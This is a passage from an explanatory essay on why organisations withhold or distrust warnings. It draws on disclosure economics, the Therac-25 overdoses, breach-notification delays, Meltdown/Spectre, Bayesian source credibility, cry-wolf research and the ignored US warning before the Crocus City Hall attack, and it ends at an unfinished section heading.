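Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Firms first decide how much to invest and share, and then set prices. A firm that shares risks a leak that would drive customers away, but customers who know that the firms cooperate also trust their products more. Sharing therefore raises demand for the rival's product, the rival raises its price, and the firm that shared can charge more too. This matters most when products are close substitutes, because price competition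 is fiercest then. They therefore predict more sharing in more competitive industries, and also by larger firms.

The prediction depends on how customers react. If sharing by one firm made customers less willing to buy from the other, perhaps by reminding them how often such products fail, neither firm in the model would share anything. Shared information can also leak. In January 2003, the security company NGSS cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws, because it believed CERT had passed NGSS's findings to potential competitors. Competition authorities also have a reason to be suspicious of sharing, because in the model part of the firms' gain comes from charging customers higher prices.

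### What customers can infer from silence

Customers can draw conclusions from what a company leaves out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that this can force companies to reveal everything. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the reasoning, known as the unraveling argument. Suppose five firms sell similar machines and have had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 accidents. Customers know these numbers but not which firm has which. The firm with no accidents publishes its record. Customers now expect a silent firm to have had 2.5 accidents on average, so the firm with one accident publishes too. The average among silent firms rises to 3, the firm with two publishes, and so on. In the end only the firm with four accidents is silent, and customers can work out that it had four.

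For this to work, customers have to know that the firm has the information and be able to check what it publishes, and publishing has to be free. Warnings often meet none of these conditions. In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye worked out what happens when a firm might not have the information.

A firm that knows its product is dangerous can benefit from staying quiet because customers cannot tell it apart from firms that never investigated. In a hypothetical market of 100 manufacturers, 20 sell a machine with a dangerous fault. Half of those 20 and half of the other 80 have tested their machines and know the result. The 40 that know their machine is safe publish their tests, while the 10 that know of a fault keep quiet. The 50 that never tested have nothing to publish, although 10 of them also sell a faulty machine. Of the 60 silent firms, 20 therefore have a fault, so a customer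 who reasons correctly puts the risk from a silent firm at one in three. A firm that admitted its fault would raise that to a certainty.

If 90% of the firms had investigated, only 28 would be silent, and the risk from a silent firm would be 71%. A law that requires companies to investigate can therefore make silence more revealing, even if it doesn't require them to publish what they find. Without such a law, a company can benefit from not investigating thoroughly.

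*Silence is Safest* adds that a company may stay silent because it does not know what its audience wants to hear. A detailed fault report might reassure a hospital's engineers but alarm the company's investors.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, the Canadian government-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed eleven of the machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct what AECL told its customers.

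The first overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out to a safe strength. Three days later, the company's engineers told him it could not. Still also told colleagues and a professional organisation about the problem. By his account in CCNR's *Fatal Dose*, AECL then phoned to say that such talk was libel unless he had proof.

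On 26 July, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, by an AECL technician's later estimate. A typical treatment dose is about 200. AECL knew of the injury and sent an engineer to investigate. On 1 August it wrote to four American users and told them to check the position of one component before each treatment, but did not mention that a patient had been injured. AECL suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines and told hospitals that they were now at least 100,000 times safer.

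In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns, and the hospital wrote to AECL. The company replied in February 1986 with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not be responsible. Leveson and Turner quote the reply as adding that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage to this or other patients". A month later, the machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed a man during treatment on his back. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says that when he asked AECL about other cases, its staff told him they knew of no overexposures. The hospital looked for an electrical fault, found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, it overdosed another man, and both men later died.

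Hager and the machine's operator then found the cause themselves. If the operator corrected a typing mistake quickly enough, the software could set up part of the machine for one kind of treatment and part for another. AECL filed an accident report with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 15 April.

AECL's staff may not have lied. They thought the Hamilton accident had a different cause, which they had fixed, and FDA investigators found that the company had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents. It did not investigate the Marietta case even after the patient sued in November 1985. But the hospitals were asking about injuries, and AECL knew of at least one. Silence would have left the hospitals guessing, like the customers in Dye's model. AECL's assurance was worse because it gave them a reason to stop looking.

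In February 1986 nobody had found the software fault, so a warning could not have included instructions for avoiding it. But if Hager had known about three similar burns at other hospitals, he would have had good reason to keep the machine switched off.

The law did little to make up for this. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not until Congress changed the law in 1990. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures that occurred in hospitals. Therac-25 users got most of their information from one another. Users of an older model, the Therac-20, also heard about the problem, and a physicist in Chicago found that it had the same software error. The error only blew fuses on the Therac-20, because that model had hardware safeguards.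 The physicist told the FDA, which notified the other users.

### What do security staff say stops them?

In cybersecurity, people approve of sharing more than they do it. Digitalisation World's *Threat intelligence is critical* describes a survey of 100 professionals at a 2025 conference, 92% of whom called collaboration and information sharing crucial or very important. Intel's security division asked a more pointed question in a survey of about 500 professionals in 2015. According to The Paypers' *Only 42 percent of infosec pros use shared threat intelligence*, 63% said they might contribute their own data if they could do so securely and privately, but only 24% were "very likely" to. People whose companies did not take part in sharing gave these reasons:

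| Reason | Share of non-participants |
|---|---|
| Corporate policy | 54% |
| Industry regulations | 24% |
| Lack of information | 24% |
| Fear that others would link the data to them or their employer | 21% |

Other studies put rules near the top of the list of obstacles. In a practitioner survey described in Pulsedive's *Sharing, Compared Part 3*, legal liability and sharing restrictions were the biggest challenges, and fear of retaliation by attackers came last. The MIT paper *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Incentives and Barriers* sorts the obstacles into eight categories, beginning with constitutional and legal ones, and lists trust in the recipients as a major reason to share. Abraham, Bélanger and Daultrey (2025) interviewed forty experts for *Promoting Research on Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing in Ecosystems* and identified eleven factors, some technical and others social or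 psychological.

These answers do not rule out the economists' explanation. Respondents who cite "corporate policy" leave out the reason for the policy, which could be fear of lawsuits, concern about rivals or general caution. Few people will say in a survey that their employer is a free-rider. Companies that sell security products also ran several of the surveys, and they benefit if sharing looks like a problem that better tools can solve. *Sharing Is Caring* (2023), which examines the literature and nearly ten years of openly shared threat data, concludes that unhelpful perceptions, such as excessive worry about confidentiality, hold back sharing most. It also finds free-riding that no single company can end.

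Fear of antitrust law may be partly a misperception too. FedScoop's *Industry eager to receive, hesitant to share cyber threat data* notes that companies worried about antitrust claims even though the US Cybersecurity Act of 2015 exempted sharing cyber threat information. Still, the exemption was temporary. Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and revived it the following month.

### Late notices to regulators

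Many countries require companies to report data breaches. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) received 409 notifications in the first half of 2023. According to its *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2023* (2023), 26% of organisations took more than 30 days to notify the regulator after becoming aware of the incident.

The regulator blamed some of these delays on companies doing tasks one after another that they could have done together. After a ransomware attack, one organisation finished a forensic investigation before checking whose data the attackers had taken, which delayed its warning to the people affected by five months. Another did both at once and warned people within 20 days. Some companies also withhold details. An IT provider told 20 healthcare clients that hackers had compromised their patients' data, but refused to give the regulator the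 clients' names because it did not have their consent. It handed over the list when the regulator used its legal powers.

Reporting seems to have become faster. The OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025) found that the regulator heard about 52% of breaches in less than ten days. The OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* reports a record 1,205 notifications that year, which could reflect more breaches, better reporting or both. These figures exclude breaches that companies never reported.

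A company may report a breach late because it failed to recognise it, not because it wanted to conceal it. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, in *PBN4406 [2026] NZPrivCmr 2* (2026), describes a law practice that took six months to report an intruder in an email account. The practice received the forensic findings in May 2025 but did not realise that they also showed a privacy breach. The office manager was responsible for privacy but lacked adequate training. Of the eight steps, this warning failed at recognition, before anyone could decide to withhold it.

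Other companies say they must investigate a known breach before reporting it, and regulators differ on whether to accept this defence. The insurer Menora Mivtachim learned on 12 November 2025 that an insurance agent could see other people's policy data, and told Israel's privacy authority 15 days later. It argued that its duty to report began only when its internal checks were complete. The authority replied that a first report can be partial, and fined the company 256,000 shekels, according to Globes' *Menora Mivtachim fined 256,000 shekels over delay in reporting a security incident* (2026). The genetic-testing company 23andMe also missed the 72-hour deadline in European and British law, because it first identified the people affected. Mondaq's *The 23andMe Cyber Saga Continues At A Global Scale…* notes that Spain fined it €400,000 for the delay, while the British regulator accepted its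 explanation.

Israel's approach makes more sense if the aim is to warn people in time. A company can send a short notice on the first day and correct it later. But if an early notice exposes the company to lawsuits before it knows the facts, its lawyers will advise it to wait. A fine as small as Menora's may not change that advice.

### Meltdown, Spectre and the case for secrecy

Companies have a stronger case for delaying a warning when it could help someone cause the harm. If a company publishes a security flaw before a fix exists, attackers learn what to exploit, while most users can do little to protect themselves.

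Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. To save time, processors run some instructions before checking whether they should. They discard the results of any they shouldn't have run, but traces remain in the chip's fast memory, and a malicious program could use those traces to work out passwords and other secrets. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported the problem to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies agreed to keep it secret until 9 January 2018 while they prepared fixes, far longer than the 90 days Google's researchers normally allow. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system, the press published the story on 2 January, and the companies went public the next day.

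Few people dispute that the companies needed some secrecy, since the fixes required work by chipmakers, operating-system developers and cloud providers, but there was disagreement about whom they told first. Intel had informed a small group of large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government, whose computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the news. Critics pointed out that the Chinese government might have known about the flaws before the US government did. Intel told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting them.

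Telling Alibaba made practical sense because it runs a huge cloud service and had to protect it. Smaller cloud companies had to protect their services too, but many heard nothing until January. On the day of the announcement, the largest providers could tell customers that they had already protected most of their systems, while smaller competitors were only starting. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, were told in late December. CERT's coordination centre, which advises the public on such flaws, had no advance notice. It first recommended replacing the processor, but soon changed its advice to installing software updates.

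Secrecy is easiest to defend when attackers do not know about a flaw, users cannot yet protect themselves and someone is working on a fix. It becomes harder to justify as time passes, because others may find the same flaw. Three teams discovered Meltdown independently and two discovered Spectre, all within months of one another, so a hostile group could have found them too. Once attackers are using a flaw, silence mostly keeps their victims from defending themselves. Each additional company that learns the secret may leak it, which is a reason to keep the group small, but not to choose its members by how much they buy.

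A company may ask for more time whether it is protecting the public or its share price. A deadline set in advance by an outsider, like Google's 90 days, limits the delay either way, although Google agreed to extend it in this case. AECL had no such case for secrecy, because nobody was trying to attack patients through the Therac-25, and a hospital that learned of the overdoses could have protected its patients the same day by switching the machine off.

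## How much does trust in the source change the effect of a warning?

Hospitals kept using dangerous Therac-25 machines partly because they trusted the maker's assurances. Trusting the wrong source can do as much harm as ignoring a sound warning, so recipients need to judge how much weight each source deserves. Probability theory offers a rough way to do this, but recipients follow it only in part.

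### What a rational recipient would believe

Suppose the water regulator in the earlier example thinks there is a 1% chance in any given week that some pump is dangerous. One water company, which it knows well, sends a warning in 80% of the weeks when there is a danger and in 5% of the weeks when there is none. Over 10,000 weeks there would be a danger in 100, and the company would warn in 80 of them. It would also warn in 495 of the 9,900 safe weeks. Only 80 of its 575 warnings would be true, so each one raises the chance of danger from 1% to about 14%. Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in one line:

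P(danger | warning) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14.

Now a company that the regulator has never heard from sends a warning. The company may be as reliable as the first one, or it may warn in 30% of weeks whether or not there is a danger. If the regulator thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, it should expect the company to warn in 55% of dangerous weeks and 17.5% of safe ones. The warning then raises the chance of danger to only about 3%. If a second unknown company independently sends the same warning, the chance rises to about 9%.

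Whether the regulator should act also depends on how the harm it could prevent compares with the burden of acting. If the harm is 20 times as large as the burden, acting is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1/20, or 5%. The regulator should therefore ignore a warning from one unknown company but act on warnings from two.

| What the regulator has heard | Chance of danger | Acting pays if the harm costs more than |
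|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 100 times the cost of acting |
| One unknown source | 3.1% | 32.5 times |
| Two independent unknown sources | 9.1% | 11 times |
| One source known to be good | 13.9% | 7.2 times |

Trust in the source makes no difference at the extremes. If the harm would cost 200 times as much as the precaution, acting is justified without any warning. If it would cost only five times as much, acting is not justified even when a trusted source warns of it. Between these extremes, trust matters, so an official who ignored a stranger's warning may have made the right decision even if the warning was true, although an inquiry after the disaster is unlikely to agree.

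The warnings from the two unknown companies count for so much only because they are independent. If the second company is repeating what it heard from the first, its warning adds nothing, and the chance of danger stays at 3%. With these numbers, the regulator should not act if it thinks there is more than about a 28% chance that the second company is repeating the first.

### Why motive matters as well as competence

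The bad source in this example is careless. Other sources know the facts but want the recipient to act against its own interest. Economists call messages that cost nothing to send and that the recipient cannot check *cheap talk*. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a recipient can learn from cheap talk when the sender's interests differ from the recipient's.

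Suppose a fault's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the regulator wants its response to match the severity. A rival of the pump maker knows the severity but wants a response 10 points stronger. If the regulator took the rival's numbers at face value, the rival would report a fault of 30 as 40. Once the regulator learned to subtract 10, the rival would start adding 20, and as this continued the numbers would soon become meaningless.

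The rival can still credibly send a coarser message, calling a fault "minor" if it is below 30 and "serious" if it is above. The regulator responds with the average for each group, which is 15 or 65. If the fault is exactly 30, the rival wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 30 it does better by saying "minor", and above 30 by saying "serious", so it tells the truth. If the rival wanted only 2 points more than the regulator, it could credibly distinguish up to five grades of severity. If it wanted 25 points more, the regulator could learn nothing from it.

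So a recipient can be right to discount a warning from a very well-informed source. Stalin, who suspected Britain of trying to draw him into its war, gave little weight to British warnings of a German attack in 1941. But general hostility is a poor guide to motive. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who wants the same response as the recipient can reveal everything, while talk is worthless between two parties whose interests are exactly opposed. Two companies that compete for every customer may still both lose if one has an accident, as in the game between rivals above. Recipients can judge motive better by asking whether the source would gain from a false alarm about the particular danger.

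People seem to be more trusting than cheap-talk theory predicts. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) surveys laboratory experiments on cheap talk. In a well-known experiment by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006), senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers relied more on their messages, than the theory predicts.

In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a recipient does not know whether a source is a friend or an enemy, and the source becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information. An enemy has a reason to do this too, until it can gain more from a lie than from keeping its reputation. For example, an enemy whose reputation is worth 10 to it over the coming years will not lie to gain 6, but will lie to gain 15. A company's long record of accurate warnings about leaking valves is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when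 the company sends a warning that would bankrupt its competitor.

Recipients who cannot wait for a source to build a track record can look for warnings that an unreliable source would not send. Suppose the unknown company shuts down its own plant when it sends the warning. If a good source would always do this and a careless one never would, the regulator can treat the company like the one it knows well, and its estimate of the chance of danger rises from 3% to 14%. The shutdown is persuasive only because it is expensive. If the plant was already due to close for maintenance that week, a careless company could have done the same.

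Penalties for reporting an outbreak, such as the travel bans on South Africa, discourage warnings but also make the warnings that governments do send more believable. Few governments would report a made-up variant if they expected to lose tourists as a result.

Evidence that the recipient can check works even when the sender is untrustworthy. If the company attaches the pump's logs, the regulator has to trust only that the logs are genuine. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of models. At one end is cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, and at the other the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. The company falls between the two if its staff could go to prison for forging the logs.

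### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

Psychologists have measured how much a source's name matters by giving people the same text attributed to different sources. In Hovland and Weiss's *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Yale students read four short articles, on antihistamine drugs, a steel shortage, the future of cinemas, and whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy. Others read that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy. The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

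| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Facts correct just after reading, out of 4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Net opinion change towards the article, just after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net opinion change, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Each percentage is the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's view, minus the share in which a student moved away. Students learned the facts equally well whichever source was named, but at first they were much more willing to accept the conclusion from a source they trusted. The effect varied widely by subject. On atomic submarines, the figure was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*, even though some of *Pravda*'s readers had the version that said such a submarine was practicable. The US Navy launched one in 1954. On cinemas, the figure was slightly higher for a film-gossip columnist than for *Fortune* magazine.

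The students' earlier opinions mattered about as much as the source. Among those who already agreed with a trusted author, 72% thought the facts justified the conclusion, compared with 50% of those who disagreed or had no opinion. For distrusted authors, the figures were 51% and 37%. The experiment cannot show whether this difference came from stubbornness or reasonable doubt. A surprising claim is a reason to doubt whoever makes it. For example, before the unknown company writes to the regulator, there is a 50% chance that it is a good source. Once it sends a warning, that chance should fall to 16%, because dangers are rare and careless sources warn more often.

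Later research found a smaller average effect. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis that put the immediate effect of source credibility on attitudes at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations. At that size, a random reader of the more credible source would be more persuaded than a random reader of the less credible one only about 60% of the time. Readers in such studies are also usually forming opinions, with much less at stake than an official deciding whether to order a recall.

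The last row of the table shows that after four weeks, students who had read a trusted source had lost much of their new opinion, while those who had read a distrusted source agreed with it more than before. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion the *sleeper effect*. Most students could still name the source if asked, so Hovland and Weiss suggested that they had stopped thinking of it when they thought about the subject. A rational recipient who had good reason to give *Pravda* little weight at first would still give it little weight a month later.

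Other researchers had great trouble reproducing the sleeper effect, and a 1973 review recommended giving up on it. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reported 17 experiments on when it occurs. It appeared reliably when people noted the important arguments, learned only afterwards that they should distrust the message, and then immediately rated how trustworthy its source was. In the last experiment, the effect size was 0.30 when the discrediting information followed the message and −0.08, or essentially zero, when it came first. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the available studies and also found a stronger effect when the discrediting information came last. The studies averaged only 27 people in the groups that mattered, too few to detect a small effect, which helps explain the years of contradictory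 results.

A duty officer normally sees the sender's name before reading a report, so the sleeper effect is unlikely to make a true warning from a distrusted source more believable, and it would usually come too late anyway. The effect is more of a problem when a false warning spreads and someone discredits it afterwards. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that labels warning readers about fake news helped only briefly. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people at first believed claims less if they were labelled as advertising, but the label made much less difference when they judged the same claims again later.

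### Are false alarms as damaging as people think?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked students how invented news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news generally lowered trust by more than good news raised it. The only good news that had much effect was the creation of a local advisory board with the legal power to shut the plant down, which would have let residents protect themselves without trusting the managers.

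Some of this asymmetry is rational. In the regulator's example, a careless source is six times as likely as a good one to raise an alarm in a safe week (30% against 5%). A false alarm therefore cuts the odds that an unknown company is good from 1:1 to 1:6. A correct warning raises them only to 8:3, because careless sources are sometimes right by luck. The company needs two correct warnings to make up for one false alarm. Its next warning would raise the chance of danger to 5.4%, barely enough to act on, after one correct warning, but to just 1.4% after one false alarm.

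Not issuing warnings in safe weeks should also build trust. A good source issues no warning in 95% of safe weeks and a careless one in 70%, so six safe weeks without a warning would restore the trust lost through one false alarm. Recipients are unlikely to give a company credit for this, because nobody records the absence of a warning.

If the regulator already knows a source's record, one more false alarm should not reduce its trust in that source. Even the good company is wrong in 86% of its warnings because dangerous weeks are rare, so the regulator should expect false alarms from it. The *cry-wolf effect*, in which false alarms make people less willing to respond to later warnings, is rational only when people learn something new about the source from a false alarm.

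Tornadoes provide the best evidence from real disasters. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, with other factors held constant. They estimated that the fall in the national false-alarm rate over the period had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

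Survey responses do not fit this result. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. They found that neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether residents took protective action. The paper puts the national share of false alarms at 75%. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate did not correlate with the real one. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

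Both studies have weaknesses. People who ignore sirens may not admit it in a survey. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries but could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. Places where tornadoes are hard to detect might have both more false alarms and more deaths, even if nobody there had lost trust in the sirens. Residents also do not know their county's false-alarm rate, so it can influence them only indirectly, perhaps through the few warnings they remember. The casualty figures are a good reason to take the cry-wolf effect seriously, but they do not establish that distrust caused the deaths.

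False alarms waste time even if they don't damage trust. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, so they miss more tornadoes and give residents less time to take cover. Simmons told the Monitor that reducing false alarms had merit. But he and Sutter had found that false alarms and lead times had roughly equal effects on casualties, which suggested that the weather service could not save lives by raising or lowering its threshold.

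### Advice or probabilities?

Experiments can vary the false-alarm rate while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to manage a town's roads in winter. On each of 60 nights they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting paid whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer advised some groups to salt at a 10% chance of frost, which produced many false alarms, and others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. Half the groups also saw each night's chance of frost.

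| Advised salting from | False alarms, as share of advice to salt | Trust (1 to 6) | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of frost | 68% | 2.3 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.6 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.7 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.8 | $1,042 | $997 |

The costs are averages based on the chance of frost each night, so luck does not affect them. Students with the most false alarms would have averaged about $963 if they had always followed the computer's advice. They averaged $1,084, the same as a comparison group that got no advice, so the false alarms wiped out the savings the advice could have given them.

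Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance did not always rise with it. Compliance was highest in the two middle groups and lower in the group with the fewest false alarms, where the computer missed many frosts. A small cut in false alarms, from 64% to 60%, made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called the cry-wolf effect they found real but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Showing students the chance of frost improved their compliance and decisions.

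Probabilities may help because they change what counts as an error. A computer's advice to salt the roads looks wrong if no frost comes, but a forecast of a 30% chance of frost does not, because most nights with that forecast have no frost. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tested this idea more abstractly. In its first study, 240 students played 100 rounds in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Each student got the probability of the loss, a flat recommendation, both or neither.

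Recommendations alone worked better when the best choice was the one students would have made without a forecast. Probabilities worked better when students needed to do something different, and recommendations to do so were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Forecasts that gave both kept most of the advantages of each. Bolton and Katok also tried explaining how they had arrived at the recommendations, but found little evidence that an explanation could replace the probabilities.

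Following most warnings means departing from routine, so these results support stating a probability alongside the advice. However, the players were students with a few dollars at stake, and they could see the outcome of every round. A health ministry may receive only one warning of a new disease in ten years. Its source may also have no reliable way to estimate a probability, and a made-up 30% would deserve no more trust than advice given without one.

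Explaining a false alarm afterwards may also protect trust. Mileti and Sorensen concluded from their review of disaster research that false alarms need not weaken people's response to later warnings if people understand why the alarm was false. A regulator that learns the dosing readings came from a broken sensor has less reason to think the company careless than one that hears nothing more.

### Checking before acting

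Before acting, people usually seek the confirmation that Mileti and Sorensen described. They phone relatives, turn on another channel, look outside or check what the neighbours are doing. They do this even when the warning comes from a trusted official, and emergency managers often see it as a dangerous delay.

In the regulator's example, checking is often the best response, even when the warning alone doesn't justify a precaution. After a single warning from an unknown company, the chance of danger is 3.1%, too low to justify spending 1 on a precaution against a harm of 20. Ignoring the warning has an expected cost of 0.62. A conclusive check would let the regulator take the precaution only if the danger was real, reducing the expected cost to 0.03 plus the price of the check. The regulator should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.58 for the check, more than half the price of the precaution.

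Delay matters more when the source is reliable. The regulator would act at once on a warning from the company it knows well, at a cost of 1. Waiting for a free and conclusive check is better only if a real danger has less than about a one-in-three chance of doing its harm before the check is finished. There is plenty of time to check a warning about a slow fault in a pump, but almost none when a tornado is a few minutes away.

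A sender that wants fast action can make its warning quicker to check by attaching the logs, naming an engineer who will answer the phone, or asking a second organisation with its own data to send its findings at the same time. No single source is credible to everyone, so Mileti and Sorensen recommended that officials issue public warnings jointly with scientists and other organisations that different groups trust.

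The recipient of a warning also has to choose whom to ask for confirmation. The hospital in Yakima was right to check whether the Therac-25 had burned its patient, but it asked the manufacturer, AECL, which had the most to lose by confirming it.

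## Why do governments dismiss true warnings from rivals and allies?

The hospitals that used the Therac-25 believed a source they had reason to doubt. Governments have made the opposite mistake, dismissing true warnings because they distrusted the sender. Distrust is rarely the whole explanation, since some of the same governments acted on other warnings from the same rival, and some also dismissed warnings from their own spies and allies.

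### The Crocus City Hall attack

On 6 March 2024, American officials privately told Russia that Islamic State was planning attacks in Moscow. According to The Washington Post, they named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the city's edge, as a possible target, and mentioned a plan to attack a synagogue. The next day, the US embassy publicly warned American citizens that extremists had "imminent plans" to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and advised them to avoid such gatherings for 48 hours.

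Russia seems to have taken the warning seriously at first. Hours before the public alert, the Federal Security Service (FSB) said it had killed Islamic State militants who had been planning to attack a Moscow synagogue, as The Moscow Times' *U.S. Embassy in Moscow Warns of 'Imminent' Terrorist Attack* (2024) reported. The FSB may already have been watching this group, but the timing and the target match the American tip. Islam Khalilov, a 15-year-old who worked in the coat check at Crocus, said that staff were told what to do in an attack, and that security checks became stricter and included dogs.

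Some US officials told the Post that after the 48 hours passed without an attack, the Russians may have concluded that the information was wrong and relaxed. To use invented numbers, if the FSB had thought there was a 50% chance that the plot was real, and a 70% chance that a real plot would lead to an attack within two days, then two quiet days should have lowered the chance that it was real to 23%. If the extra security had halved the chance of an attack in those two days, the quiet would have been weaker evidence, and the chance should have fallen only to 39%. Either result would justify keeping guards and dogs at a full concert hall. The attackers also had no reason to keep to the embassy's 48 hours, which were advice to Americans about where to go.

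On 19 March, President Vladimir Putin told senior FSB officers that the Western warnings resembled "outright blackmail" and were meant to frighten Russians and destabilise the country. In the same speech he told the FSB to "seriously strengthen anti-terrorist work", according to Interfax's *Putin orders Russian security services step up counter-terrorism operations*. But he said the FSB's most important work was in Ukraine, whose government he accused of terrorism.

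Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus and set fire to the building, meeting no significant resistance. Russian media reported that specialised police took more than an hour to arrive and then waited another half hour before going in. Islamic State claimed the attack, but Putin blamed Ukraine without offering evidence.

Putin may not have believed what he said in his speech. Russia had held a presidential election a few days before it, and the Kremlin had wanted a high turnout. Mark Galeotti, a British expert on Russia's security services, suggested in RFE/RL's *What A Missed Terror Warning Says About U.S.-Russian Ties And Putin's Thinking* that Putin took the public alert for an attempt to frighten voters. That would explain Putin's anger about the alert, but not why the FSB failed to protect a venue named in a private message.

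Junior officers also had reasons to keep quiet. Andrei Soldatov, who studies the Russian services, told the Financial Times in *Why Russian intelligence dismissed US warnings of terror threat* that Moscow had accused some officials who handled contacts with the Americans of treason. An officer who received an American tip would have to persuade his superiors to trust it, and seeming to take the American side could damage his career. A tip could therefore be ignored even if the officer who received it believed it.

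After the attack, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service said the American information was "too general" to identify the attackers. The Post presents the naming of Crocus as directly contradicting this, but both accounts could be true. The FSB needed only an address to protect the building, but it needed the plotters' names to arrest them. The United States may have held some details back. Antiwar.com's *NYT: US Didn't Give Russia All the Information It Had About Moscow Terrorist Plot* quotes a New York Times report that officials shared only what was necessary because they feared Russia might discover their sources.

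### Why the United States warned a rival

American intelligence agencies have a policy called the duty to warn. The idea is several decades old, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015), and the agencies emphasized it more after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in Africa in 1998. Director of National Intelligence James Clapper made it a formal rule in July 2015 with Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*.

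Under the directive, an agency with "credible and specific" information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victims or those responsible for protecting them, whatever the victims' nationality. One senior officer checks that the information is good enough for a meaningful warning, and a different one decides whether to waive the duty. Agencies may stay silent if the victim already knows of the threat or is a terrorist or drug trafficker, if they have no reasonable way to deliver the warning, or if it would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources or operations. Otherwise, they must resolve doubts in favour of warning. They must record their decisions, but a victim cannot sue them for staying silent.

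This rule makes officials less likely to withhold warnings, because they do not have to decide whether a hostile government deserves help. It should also make a warning slightly more credible. If American agencies warn everyone, a warning to Moscow is little evidence of what Washington wants from Russia. But the recipient has to believe that the Americans follow their own rule, and the exceptions leave room for doubt.

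The duty to warn is less helpful once the warning arrives. As Newsday pointed out after the Crocus attack, it does not oblige the recipient to listen. Agencies also remove anything that could reveal how they got the information, which is the evidence a suspicious recipient would want to see, and they may even deliver the warning anonymously.

### When the same rivals did listen

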